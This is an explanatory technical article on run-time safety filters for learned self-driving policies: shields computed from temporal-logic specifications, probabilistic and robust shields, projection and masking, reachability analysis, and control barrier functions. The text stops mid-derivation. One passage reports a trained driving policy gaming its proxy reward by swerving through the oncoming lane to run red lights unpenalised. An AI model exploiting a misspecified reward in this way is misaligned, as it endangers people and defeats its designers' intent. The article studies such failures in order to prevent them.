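# Safety Shields and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety as Limits on a Self-Driving Car's Actions

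## How a learned driving policy chooses, and where a filter acts

A self-driving car's policy is the rule that turns sensor readings into steering, throttle and braking. Today it is usually a neural network trained on recordings of human driving, in simulation, or both. Training does not guarantee how the network will behave in situations it has not met, so developers often add a filter, a component that checks the policy's actions at run time and blocks, replaces or adjusts some of them. Two kinds of filter have a developed mathematical theory. One is the shield, which engineers compute in advance from a formal safety specification and a model of the environment. The other is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model of safe distances that the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017.

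A self-driving car is in the middle lane of a motorway, behind a lorry, with its exit 400 metres ahead on the right. The policy selects a slight right turn and a little more speed, aiming for an 18-metre gap between two cars in the next lane. The filter computes what would happen if the front car braked hard just after the merge, finds that the self-driving car could not stop in the space left, and removes every action that steers right. The car can still go straight on, faster or slower. It slows down, and either a larger gap opens or it misses the exit. The policy network is unchanged and still ranks the merge first, but the filter prevents the car from carrying it out.

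### States, actions and returns

The standard mathematical model for such choices is the Markov decision process. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines it as a finite set of states with one starting state, a finite set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function gives the probability of every possible next state for each state and action. The reward function assigns a number to each step from one state to the next. On the motorway, a state is the position and speed of the car, the lorry and every other vehicle nearby, plus the lanes and the distance to the exit. An action is a steering angle and an acceleration. The transition function covers everything the car does not control, including whether the driver behind the gap makes room.

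A working system can use fairly small numbers of inputs and actions. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies for the streets of Tartu, Estonia, by self-play, in which copies of one policy drive all the moving cars in a simulator. Their policy receives the positions and speeds of the nearest 63 objects and the positions of the nearest 200 pieces of road, all within 100 metres. Ten times a second it picks one of seven accelerations, from −4 to +4 m/s², and one of thirteen steering angles, from 38 degrees left to 38 degrees right, so the action set has 91 members. A filter that removed the six rightward angles, as on the motorway, would leave a permitted set of 49. The policy does not receive the full state, because the simulator gives each car a random tyre grip and leaves it out of the policy's input.

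Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, adjusts the network so as to raise its expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards over a drive, with later ones scaled down:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and "expected" means averaged over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Rewards must be summed over time because an acceleration can earn a good reward now and lead to an accident five seconds later, as *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) points out. At ten decisions a second, five seconds is fifty steps. At the moment of choice, the accident counts for about 60% of its penalty if γ is 0.99, but only about 0.5% if γ is 0.9. Engineers write Q(s, a) for the long-run value of taking action a in state s, and the natural policy picks the action with the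 highest Q.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state and action fix the probabilities of what comes next, regardless of earlier history. This assumption doesn't fit other drivers well. A driver who has already let two cars in may not let in a third, and a list of positions and speeds doesn't record that. The same three authors, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, had already raised this problem in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016), which showed that policy gradients, a family of training methods, give unbiased estimates without the assumption. In 2017 they proposed a cruder, practical remedy, which was to make a new decision every tenth of a second so that whatever the model left out soon shows up in the state.

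### The objective that designers can write down

In this kind of training, designers express what they want through the reward function. Their true objective is something like getting people to their destination promptly, comfortably and lawfully, without hurting anyone, and with ordinary good sense. Nobody has a formula for that. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats the true reward as too complex to codify exactly, so the learner never observes it. The learner instead optimises a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that approximates the true one.

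In Tartu the proxy adds 0.25 for each waypoint the car reaches along its route. It subtracts up to 1 for crossing the stop line at a red light, up to 1 + 0.1v for hitting another vehicle at v metres per second, and up to 0.01 for every tenth of a second of acceleration above 3 m/s². Small terms reward staying in the lane and continuing to move. Sisask and colleagues randomize most of the weights during training so that the roads have both careful and reckless drivers. For testing, they set those weights to their maximum.

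Their simulator represents a red light as a coloured line across only the lane that enters the junction. The trained policy sometimes swung into the oncoming lane, went round the end of the line and drove through on red without losing any reward. The researchers inspected 110 red-light violations in CARLA, another driving simulator, and attributed about 16% to this manoeuvre. Most of the rest occurred because CARLA, unlike the training reward, also penalises a car that has crossed the line but not yet fully entered the junction when the light changes. Under the true objective, waiting at the light is better than a detour through oncoming traffic, but the detour scored higher under the proxy. Training had maximised the proxy correctly, but the proxy was misspecified. It also had no term for pedestrians waiting at a crosswalk, and in 64 test scenes with such a pedestrian, the policy stopped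 in 39%.

### From the sensors to the wheels

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues divide the work of an automated car into sensing, planning and acting, and a filter like the motorway one sits at the end of planning. Cameras, joined in many cars by radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), collect data that software turns into a description of lanes, vehicles and signals. A prediction step estimates where other road users will go in the next few seconds. The policy then selects an action or, in most systems that run from sensor data straight to a plan, a trajectory. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the network outputs a series of future positions and headings, a controller converts the series into commands, and the car executes the first command before the cycle starts again. A filter can check the trajectory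 before the controller receives it, or check the controller's commands before the actuators carry them out.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes much the same order in its driverless cars. One large model fuses the sensor data, predicts what others will do and generates a trajectory, which a separate onboard layer verifies. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), that layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, and serves as a backstop when a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo calls the layer AI-based, so it is more than a list of written rules. Neither document states the limits. NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software similarly pairs a learned system with a safety-certified perception and planning system.

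A filter can also act before the policy chooses. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a shield that either gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from or checks the policy's selected action and replaces it if it is unsafe. In both positions, the shield has to act early. In their example, a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before the edge, so the filter must reject any action that leads to a state from which no later action can prevent the fall. Likewise, the filter on the motorway intervenes at the merge because it would be too late once the car in front brakes.

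### Why designers prohibit collisions and do not merely penalise them

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued in 2016 that putting a very large penalty for crashes in the reward fails as a substitute for a filter, though it would be simpler. Their argument takes only a little arithmetic.

Suppose an attempted manoeuvre receives a reward between −1 and 1, unless it ends in an accident, which has probability p and a reward of −r. Accidents then contribute −pr to the expected return. If success earns +1 and failure −1, a bold policy that completes the cut-in 95 times in 100 averages 0.90, and a timid one that completes it 85 times averages 0.70. If the bold policy also crashes once in a million attempts and the timid one never does, an accident penalty of 1,000 lowers the bold policy's average by only 0.001. The penalty must exceed 200,000 before the timid policy has the higher average. In general,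 r must be of the order of 1/p for accidents to affect the expected return as much as ordinary successes and failures, and well above 1/p if the designers want to be sure that they do.

That large penalty then ruins the estimates that training depends on. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and an outcome of −r with probability p contributes about pr² to it. Put r = 1/p and the contribution is 1/p. For p of one in a million:

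| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Penalty r | 1,000,000 |
| Contribution of accidents to the expected return | −1 |
| Contribution of accidents to the variance | about 1,000,000 |
| Variance from all other outcomes | at most 1 |

The standard deviation is therefore about 1,000, and an average over n attempts has a typical error of 1,000/√n. Getting that error down to 0.1 takes a hundred million attempts, whereas a hundred would be enough without the accident term. Most batches of training data contain no crash, and in those the bold policy looks better. When a batch does contain a crash, that single attempt outweighs all the others in it. Even a million attempts have a 37% chance of including no crash. According to Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, the usual remedy of subtracting a baseline from the return does not solve the problem, because the baseline becomes just as hard to estimate. The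 one-in-a-million accident probability used here is also generous, since they had in mind one in a billion.

Faster simulators have since weakened part of this case. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports that GigaFlow, a self-play system from 2025, trained on 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in ten days. At one crash per million kilometres, that distance would include 1,600 crashes, which is plenty to learn from. But it is only about a billion miles, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculated in 2017 that demonstrating a rate of one fatality per billion hours would take thirty billion. The simulated crashes also involve only simulated drivers. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* tested policies that almost never collided with copies of themselves, and found that this low collision rate did not carry over to traffic under a different driving model. More computing helps by producing more accidents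 of the kinds the simulator can generate, but other kinds remain as rare in training as they were.

The penalties in use are also far below 1/p. In Tartu, the largest deduction for hitting another vehicle at 15 metres per second is 2.5, the value of ten waypoints. The car also loses whatever it would have earned if the drive had continued. At one crash in a million attempts, the 2.5 deduction lowers the expected return by 2.5 millionths. Training has almost no signal to make a policy safer long before the policy reaches that crash rate.

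Raising the penalties causes a different failure. *DriveMind* (2025), which compares several reward designs, reports that when a collision penalty is the only term, the best strategy is often to stay stationary, and that a design dominated by large safety penalties gives comfortable but often over-conservative driving. The problem is that the terms are added together, so enough reward elsewhere can outweigh any penalty. Running a red light in Tartu loses at most the reward for four waypoints, which lie about five seconds apart, so it would be worth running a light that stayed red for much more than twenty seconds, though the simulated lights change within ten. Adding the terms together is therefore one way to produce undesired risk tolerance, which *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) lists among the known faults of hand-designed driving rewards.

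Prohibiting collisions outright removes them from the expected reward. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues split the policy into a learned part and a planner that involves no learning. The learned part maps the state to Desires: a target speed, a position across the lanes, and a label for whether to give way to each nearby car, take the way from it or keep clear of it. The planner then looks for the trajectory that best fits the Desires, subject to hard constraints. The trajectory may not leave the roadway or come close to any point where another car is expected to be at about the same moment. On the motorway, even if the learned part labels the car behind the gap "take way", the self-driving car does not merge unless a permitted trajectory achieves that. Training no longer has to sample crashes in order to prevent them, and the rewards can stay small.

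The only evidence in 2016 that such a car drives well was a demonstration on one simulated merge, which used proprietary software and included no comparison with other methods. The variance argument doesn't depend on that demonstration, but it shows only that penalties are a poor tool against rare disasters, not that anyone can write the right constraints. These constraints depend on predicting where the other cars will be, so they can allow a dangerous action when a prediction is wrong.

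A filter also leaves the proxy objective unchanged. If a filter forbade only collisions, the Tartu policy could still drive around the red line whenever the oncoming lane was empty. Does a smaller action set make a wrong objective safe, or does it only rule out the harms that somebody thought to specify? How much does it slow traffic and cause missed exits on ordinary days, and how much harm does it do in the unusual situation where the forbidden action would have helped?

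## Shields computed from a safety specification

An algorithm computes a shield from the safety specification and a model of the environment by working out which actions to forbid in every situation the model contains. Alshiekh and colleagues set out the classical version, which needs no information about the policy's network or rewards.

### Stating what must never happen

A safety specification states precisely what must never happen, in a form that a program can check on any sequence of states and actions, called a trace. If a trace violates the specification, some finite opening part of it already does, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. "The car never touches a wall" is a safety specification because a single contact violates it. "The car eventually takes its exit" is not, because however many times the car has driven past the exit, it could still turn round and take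 it, so no finite drive proves a violation. A shield computed from a safety specification can therefore forbid hitting a wall, but it cannot require the car to eventually take its exit.

Alshiekh and colleagues write specifications in linear temporal logic, which is ordinary logic plus a few operators for time:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X p | p holds at the next step |
| G p | p holds now and at every later step |
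| F p | p holds now or at some later step |
| p U q | q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that |

The operators can be combined in formulas such as G(¬indicating → X same_lane), which means that whenever the car is not indicating, it is still in the same lane one step later. For driving, Alshiekh and colleagues suggest rules about red lights, the speed limit and keeping to the correct lane. They leave matters such as smoothness and the passenger's preferences to the learned policy.

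### From the specification to the permitted actions

Their worked example is a hot-water tank, which is simpler than a road and has the same structure. The tank holds 100 litres. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out every second. While the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. A policy controls the valve and tries to save heating energy, which depends on the water level in a way nobody has told it. With one step per second, the specification is:

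| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| The tank never runs dry or overflows | G(0 < level < 100) |
| A valve that closes stays closed for three seconds | G(open ∧ X closed → XX closed ∧ XXX closed) |
| A valve that opens stays open for three seconds | G(closed ∧ X open → XX open ∧ XXX open) |

An algorithm first turns these formulas into an automaton, a machine that moves between finitely many states as the trace progresses. Its state records the valve's setting and whether the three seconds have passed. Breaking any rule sends it to an error state.

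The automaton doesn't describe how water behaves, so engineers add an abstraction, a simplified finite-state model that lists what the environment could do next, without probabilities. In the tank, an open valve changes the level by anything from 0 to +2 litres in a second, and a closed one by anything from −1 to 0. The abstraction must be conservative, meaning that anything that can happen in the real tank can also happen in the model. It may include events that never occur, and it may omit details that don't affect safety, such as the heater's energy use, which the policy is trying to learn.

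The automaton and the abstraction together define a two-player safety game. The environment picks how the level changes, the system picks a valve setting, and the system loses if play ever reaches the error state. Each game state pairs a state of the automaton with a state of the abstraction. Alshiekh and colleagues merge all breaches into one error state and all behaviour that contradicts the abstraction into one "paradise" state, which leaves 602 states in the tank's game. The system wins automatically in the paradise state because the shield only has to work in environments that match the abstraction. If the pipe actually delivered 3 litres a second, the real tank could overflow even though the system had already won the game.

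The next step is to find the winning region W, the set of states from which the system can avoid the error state for ever, whatever the environment does. The standard method works backwards. Write δ(g, l, a) for the state that follows g when the environment produces observation l and the system takes action a:

W₀ = all states except the error state

Wₙ₊₁ = the states g in Wₙ where, for every l, some action a has δ(g, l, a) in Wₙ

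The sets shrink until they stop changing, and the final set is W. The permitted set in state g after observation l consists of every action a for which δ(g, l, a) is in W.

Suppose the valve has been closed for a while and the level is 94 litres. If the policy now opens the valve, a rule requires it to stay open for three seconds. In the worst case, 2 litres flow in each second and none flow out, so the level rises to 96, then 98, then 100, which breaks the first rule. The backward calculation first deletes the state with 98 litres and one compulsory second to go, then the state with 96 litres and two seconds to go. Opening the valve at 94 litres therefore leads out of the winning region, and the shield removes that action. At 93 litres, the level would reach 99 in the worst case, so the shield permits opening the valve. When the level is low, the tank can lose three litres after the valve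 closes and before it may reopen, so the shield keeps a filling valve open until the level reaches 4 litres.

An alarm set to go off near 100 litres would come too late. If the valve has just opened at 96 litres, safety can no longer be guaranteed, even though every reading is still normal. The motorway filter blocks the merge early for the same reason.

### What the proofs establish

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield is correct, meaning that no trace breaks the specification, whatever the policy does, and that the policy always has at least one permitted action. In their proof, play starts in the winning region W. By the definition of W, from any winning state and for any move by the environment, at least one action leads to another winning state. The shield permits only such actions, so play never leaves W, which does not contain the error state.

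The proof holds for any policy, even one that is badly trained or trained on the wrong objective. Its assumptions all concern the environment: the starting state must be in W, the abstraction must cover everything the real environment can do, and the shield must receive accurate observations. If a camera misses a lorry, the proof does not guarantee that the car will avoid hitting it.

They also prove minimal interference, meaning that the shield blocks an action only when it has to. For any blocked action, they construct an environment that fits both the abstraction and everything observed so far, by giving equal probability to every event the abstraction lists as possible. A breach of a safety specification takes finitely many steps, and in this environment every finite run of possible events has a probability above zero. If the policy took the blocked action, it would therefore risk a breach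 whatever it did afterwards. So no shield working from the same abstraction could permit the action and still be correct.

That guarantee is only relative to other shields built on the same abstraction. If the inflow in the real tank never exceeded 1.5 litres a second, opening the valve at 94 would be harmless, but the shield would still block it. A cruder abstraction causes more needless blocking, even though the theorem remains true.

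### Offering a list or correcting a choice

Alshiekh and colleagues call a shield preemptive if it gives the policy a list of permitted actions, and post-posed if it corrects the policy's choice. With a preemptive shield, the learning algorithm must handle a list that changes from step to step, and in effect faces a new decision problem with fewer actions. A post-posed shield works even with a finished policy that was never designed for a shield.

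The basic post-posed shield replaces an unsafe action with an arbitrary safe one, fixed in advance for each situation. Because the replacement could be a poor choice, Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the policy submit a ranking of actions. On the motorway, the policy might rank merging first, slowing down in its lane second, and speeding up in its lane third. The shield executes the highest-ranked safe action and chooses one outside the ranking only if every ranked action is unsafe.

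When a shield corrects actions during training, it is unclear what reward to record for the action the policy chose. If the policy chooses to merge and the shield makes the car go straight on instead, training can record a penalty for the merge, which teaches the policy that merging there is bad without the car ever having tried it. Alternatively, training can credit the merge with the reward the car earned by going straight on. The policy then has no reason to stop choosing the merge, because the shield replaces it every time, and the car will merge if the shield is removed.

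Alshiekh and colleagues point out that even punishment gives no guarantee that the final policy avoids unsafe actions, so the shield must stay on after training under either scheme. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when it does not. They trained agents to play a two-player version of the computer game Snake, where a collision loses or ties the game, and rewarded wins in a way that encouraged risky play. Some agents trained behind a shield that also deducted 100 points for every blocked action. Each finished policy then played 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without:

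| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, no penalty | 698 | 906 |
| Shield blocking above 1% risk, with penalty | 776 | 919 |
| Shield blocking above 50% risk, with penalty | 741 | 925 |

Training history hardly mattered while the shield was on. When it was removed, all three agents trained with a shield performed worse and had more collisions than the agent trained without one. The penalties helped only in part. Könighofer and colleagues suspect that this is because the agent is penalized for a risky move several steps before any crash, which makes it harder to learn from the penalty. If driving resembles Snake in this respect, a developer who trains a car with a shield and then removes it should expect the car to be less safe than one trained without a shield.

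### The car experiment

Alshiekh and colleagues tested a simple simulated self-driving car that drives clockwise around a block in a square of 480 by 480 pixels. At every step, the car moves 3 pixels and can turn by at most 7.5 degrees. Its policy is a neural network with three hidden layers, four inputs (two coordinates, plus the sine and cosine of the heading) and eight outputs, one for each heading it can request. The car earns a reward for each clockwise step and a penalty for each anticlockwise one. If it hits a wall, it receives a penalty and restarts.

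The specification is that the car must not hit a wall. The shield's only input is which sides of the car are within 60 pixels of a wall. At full lock the car's turning radius is about 23 pixels, so 60 pixels is ample room to turn away. Computing either type of shield took two seconds. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.

The result confirms that the construction works with a neural network, but it provides very little evidence about how it would work in traffic. The walls do not move, the car has only one speed, and there are no other drivers whose behaviour the abstraction could misrepresent.

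### Permitting a small risk

The classical shield blocks any action that has a nonzero probability of leading to a breach. This worst-case approach is very restrictive around other drivers. On a motorway, the car in the next lane could always swerve without warning, so a shield whose abstraction includes this possibility permits almost no driving. Engineers can assume that such events will not happen, or they can assign them probabilities and accept a small risk.

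*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes software that takes the second approach. For every state and action, the software computes the probability of a breach if the policy takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield permits the action if this probability is no higher than a chosen threshold. If no action qualifies, it permits the least risky ones. The software can also apply the worst-case assumption to other agents alone, treating them as opponents who always make the worst move.

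However, a shield that judges each action separately can let the risk of the whole run exceed the limit. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, give an example with two decisions followed by an unavoidable 10% chance of disaster. At each decision the agent can play safe or take a gamble that itself has a 10% chance of disaster. If the limit for the whole run is 20%, the agent can gamble once, for a total risk of 1 − 0.9² = 19%, but not twice, for a total of 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%. At the first decision, a threshold shield calculates 19% for gambling and then playing safe, and permits the gamble. If the agent survives, the shield calculates 19% again at the second decision and permits that gamble too. Pranger and Könighofer's claim that their shields provably enforce the threshold therefore holds in this example only for each action taken alone,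 not for the whole run.

So the shield needs a memory of the risks already taken, but Heck and colleagues prove that memory is not enough to recover both classical guarantees. Suppose chance sends the agent left or right with equal probability, and on each side it can choose a safe action or one that always ends in disaster. The limit on the probability of disaster is 50%. A policy that chooses the disastrous action only on the left meets the limit exactly, as does one that chooses it only on the right. A policy that chooses it on both sides ends in disaster every time. A shield that never interferes with an acceptable policy has to permit the disastrous action on both sides, so it also permits the third policy. Each run reaches only one side, so the shield has no information about what the policy would have done on the other. A version of this five-state example exists for every limit strictly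 between 0 and 1.

Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which assumes that the policy would have acted safely everywhere else. It permits every acceptable policy, but also some unacceptable ones. Their pessimistic shield assumes worst-case behavior on the paths not taken. It guarantees that the policy stays within the limit, but in their tests it permitted no more than the classical shield did.

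Their more useful proposal is to build the shield up gradually, starting from the classical shield. The algorithm goes through recorded choices one at a time and permits each one if the worst policy the shield would then allow still meets the limit. In the example, whichever side comes first in the records gets permission to be reckless, and the other side never does. The records can come from old logs, or the shield can grow between runs from the choices it has just blocked. It must not grow during a run, which Heck and colleagues show would let unsafe policies through.

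One of their tests is a drone delivery task on a small grid, with an agent that ignores safety and crashes in 24.0% of unshielded runs. Each cell below gives the probability of a crash, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield permitted:

| Shield | Limit 1% | Limit 5% | Limit 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0%, 20.7% | 0%, 20.7% | 0%, 20.7% |
| Fixed margin above the safest action | 0.1%, 21.1% | 0.1%, 21.1% | 24.0%, about 100% |
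| Built from logs | 1.0%, 21.8% | 5.0%, 25.9% | 20.0%, 65.6% |
| Grown between runs | 0.9%, 21.4% | 4.9%, 25.4% | 16.0%, 53.8% |

The fixed-margin shield evaluates each action separately, and at the loosest setting it stops nothing. The two new shields stay within every limit. They permit many more actions than the classical shield at a limit of 20%, but barely more at 1%, and no one would accept a car that crashes on 1% of its trips. In some of the other tasks the classical shield already permitted nearly everything, so the possible gain depends heavily on the task and the agent.

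### When the probabilities are estimates

All of these calculations assume that the probabilities are correct. In practice, engineers would estimate them from data, and a shield that treats an estimate as exact can permit actions that are too risky. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each estimated probability with an interval that contains the true value with high confidence. The shield then assumes the worst values the intervals allow.

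The shield tracks risk with a budget, which starts at the permitted probability of a breach. With each action, the policy must declare the budget it would have in each possible next state. The shield accepts the declaration if the average of these budgets, under the worst probabilities in the intervals, does not exceed the current budget. Each declared budget must also cover the risk that would remain in that state even with the safest possible behaviour.

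Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy which follows these rules meets the specification in the real environment, at the chosen level of confidence. Under some conditions on the abstraction, they also prove that the best such policy comes close to the best safe policy, and closer as the intervals narrow. This is consistent with the impossibility result because the policy has to reveal its plan for both sides in advance, which is information that Heck and colleagues' shields lack. In the left-or-right example, the budget is 0.5. The policy can declare 1 for one side and 0 for the other, but declaring 1 for both would average 1 and exceed the budget.

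The experiments tested the method on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs and the game Pac-Man, using between 10 and 20,000 samples for every state and action and an overall confidence of 95%. The robust shields met the required safety level wherever they could be built. Shields based on plain estimates often missed it when samples were few, though agents using them tended to earn good rewards. With too little data, the intervals were too wide for any robust shield to meet the requirement, so the method produced none.

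The required safety levels were low for road driving. In ordinary Pac-Man, the agent had to avoid the ghost in 95% of games, and several of the other tasks required only 50%. Stricter levels need far more data. If an event never occurs in 100 samples, the upper end of the interval they use for its probability is still 3.6%, at 95% confidence for that event alone. After 20,000 samples with no occurrences, it is 0.018%. Lowering it to one in a million would take about 3.7 million samples of the same action in the same state, again with no occurrences.

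### Computing the shield during operation

A shield computed in advance has to cover every state that might arise, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of objects in the scene. The largest model in Heck and colleagues' tests has about 87,000 states. Pranger and Könighofer say their tool is limited to small state spaces because it lists every state individually. In the Tartu simulator, the policy receives the positions and speeds of 63 nearby objects. Even if each object could be in only ten places, there would be 10⁶³ combinations.

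Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, proposed computing the shield between decisions instead. In their example, a service robot travelling along a corridor has nothing to decide until it reaches the end. While it travels, the shield builds a small model of the states the robot could reach soon after its next decision, including the possible movements of the other robots, and calculates the risk of each option. When the robot arrives, the shield blocks any option whose risk is too high compared with the safest one.

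In the 2022 version of this work, computing a shield for Snake that looked 17 steps ahead took less than a second, even in the slowest of 200 computations. Looking 20 steps ahead took up to about three seconds, and the time grew exponentially beyond that. An earlier shield for a similar game, computed in advance, had taken about six hours to look only 10 steps ahead.

This saving weakens the guarantee. The online shield checks only a limited number of steps, so the agent can end up in a position where every option is dangerous. The water tank's winning region rules this out. The method also needs a model of how likely the other agents are to make each move. Its computing time has no upper bound, so Könighofer and colleagues recommend it only where the agent can wait if the answer is late. They expect it to fail when every state requires a decision. A delivery robot can wait at a junction,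 but a car at motorway speed that picks a new steering angle every tenth of a second cannot. In a car, an online shield could help choose the next street, but something much faster has to check the steering and the brakes.

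## Filters for steering and braking, and their use in cars today

A car can brake at 3.1 m/s², 3.15 m/s² or any value in between, so a filter for steering and braking cannot list every safe command. Instead, it looks for the boundary between safe and unsafe commands, and must find it again several times a second as the traffic moves. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes this boundary with a safety function φ(s, a), which equals 1 if the filter can prove action a safe in state s and 0 if it cannot. The permitted set, which contains the actions for which φ is 1, may leave out some safe actions but must never include an unsafe one.

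As in the water tank's winning region, the filter allows an action only if every state that could follow it is safe and has at least one action the filter would also allow.

### One braking decision corrected in three ways

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards the back of a stationary queue 26 metres ahead. It can brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and it chooses a new command every tenth of a second. A command is safe if the car could still stop in time by braking at 8 m/s² from the next decision onwards. Ignoring any delay in the brakes, a car that first brakes at x m/s² needs this many metres to stop:

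20(0.1) − ½x(0.1)² + (20 − 0.1x)²/16

The first two terms give the distance covered during the tenth of a second, and the last gives the stopping distance from the remaining speed. The total is 27.0 metres if the car holds its speed, 26.5 if it brakes at 2 m/s², just under 26 if it brakes at 4, and 25.0 if it brakes at 8. The permitted set is therefore braking at 4 to 8 m/s², which excludes the policy's output of 2 m/s².

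A preemptive shield uses masking. If the car had only six commands (braking at 8, 6, 4 or 2, holding its speed, or accelerating at 2), the mask would delete the last three and scale up the probabilities of the others. A network that had given the three hardest braking commands probabilities of 2%, 3% and 5% would then choose them 20%, 30% and 50% of the time. For a continuous range, Krasowski and colleagues propose shrinking the whole action set to fit the permitted set. If the network chooses braking at 2, which is 60% of the way from the hardest braking to the hardest acceleration, the car brakes at 5.6, which is 60% of the way from 8 to 4. They state this method only for permitted sets with the same centre as the action set, which isn't the case here, but the arithmetic still works.

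Replacement and projection both correct the policy's choice, as a post-posed shield does. In replacement, the substitute can be a fixed fallback manoeuvre, here full braking, or a random draw from the permitted set. Projection picks the permitted action nearest to what the policy wanted:

minimise dist(a, â) over all â with φ(s, â) = 1

The nearest permitted command to braking at 2 is braking at 4. The choice of method affects the next decision too:

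| Method | Braking now (m/s²) | Braking permitted a tenth of a second later |
|---|---|---|
| Masking, squeezed range | 5.6 | 6.3 to 8 |
| Replacement by full braking | 8 | 3.8 to 8 |
| Replacement at random | 4 to 8, on average 6 | 5.9 to 8, if the draw was 6 |
| Projection | 4 | almost exactly 8 |

Projection uses up the whole margin at once, so a tenth of a second later the car has to brake as hard as it can, even though projection looks like the gentlest option. Krasowski and colleagues saw this in their experiments, where a few unsafe proposals in a row quickly made the permitted set very small. They suggest projecting to a point somewhat inside the boundary. Full braking keeps the original metre of margin but causes a jolt.

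A filter that intervenes only at the last moment can also make a system oscillate at the edge of the safe region, as Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) warn in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*. The fallback restores some margin, the policy takes over and uses it up, and the fallback cuts in again, which creates a stop-and-go pattern. A robot can get stuck this way and never finish its task.

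The methods differ in how much computation they require. Masking has to identify every permitted command, so with the Tartu simulator's 91 commands it requires up to 91 checks, ten times a second. Replacement by a fixed manoeuvre requires one check and a manoeuvre already known to be safe. Projection requires solving an optimisation problem before the next command is due.

They also change what a policy tries during training. Projection replaces every rejected choice with braking at exactly 4, so the policy gets far more experience at that value than at any value between 4 and 8. Full-braking replacement concentrates experience at 8 in the same way. Random replacement spreads the rejected choices evenly, and masking mostly preserves the policy's own pattern of exploration.

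### Everything that could happen next

The braking calculation treated the distance and speed as exact. If the distance could be wrong by half a metre and the speed by 0.1 m/s, the car may be only 25.5 metres from the queue and moving at 20.1 m/s. Allowing for these small errors raises the minimum braking from 4 m/s² to 7, which removes three quarters of the permitted range.

Set-based reachability analysis makes this kind of allowance systematically. The filter starts from all the states that fit the sensor readings, computes a set containing every state the car could reach from them under the proposed action, and permits the action only if every state in the set is safe. The set has to account for modeling errors and disturbances such as wind, as well as measurement errors. Like the tank's abstraction, it must include everything that could happen, even if it also includes some things that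 couldn't.

Another road user's reachable set is every position it could occupy at a given moment. A car in the next lane is doing 25 m/s, and the filter uses assumed limits of 8 m/s² for its braking and 3 m/s² for its acceleration. The car will have travelled between 34 and 56 metres after two seconds, and between 39 and 88.5 metres after three, so the band of possible positions grows from 22 to 49.5 metres long. A lane change passes the check if the self-driving car's reachable set never overlaps this band at the same moment and the manoeuvre ends in a state that can stay safe, such as standing still.

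The method is fast only if the sets have convenient shapes. In their experiments, Krasowski and colleagues describe the safe region by linear inequalities, Cs ≤ q, and the reachable set as a zonotope, a symmetrical many-sided shape with its centre at c and its extent given by the columns of a matrix G. The shape lies inside the safe region exactly when

Cc + |CG|1 ≤ q

where **1** is a column of ones. Each row tests one face of the safe region: it takes the position of the centre, adds the furthest that the shape extends towards that face, and checks that the result does not cross it. For most such shapes the work grows only polynomially with the number of state variables.

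An older method, Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs reachability, treats the disturbance as an opponent, like the environment in the tank's game, and can handle safe regions of any shape. The computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Krasowski and colleagues call it infeasible for more than four. Describing a single car's position, heading and speed already takes four, because position has two coordinates.

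Worst-case assumptions about other drivers restrict a self-driving car just as much when the calculations are faster. Krasowski and colleagues note that engineers often weaken the specification to "legal" or "passive" safety, which does not count collisions that other road users made unavoidable.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function turns the safe region into a limit on the command at each instant, without computing any future sets. It is a function h(s) that is positive where the car is safe and zero on the boundary. The method applies when the state changes according to ṡ = f(s) + g(s)a, that is, when the command enters the equation linearly. An action is then permitted if

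∇h(s)·(f(s) + g(s)a) ≥ −α(h(s))

The left-hand side is the rate at which h changes under action a. On the right, α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, so the margin may shrink quickly far from the boundary, only slowly close to it, and not at all on it.

For the car behind the queue, h can be the distance d minus the stopping distance, so h = d − v²/16. At 26 metres and 20 m/s, h is 1 metre. If the car brakes at x m/s², h falls at a rate of v(1 − x/8). With α(h) = kh, the inequality becomes

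x ≥ 8(1 − kh/v)

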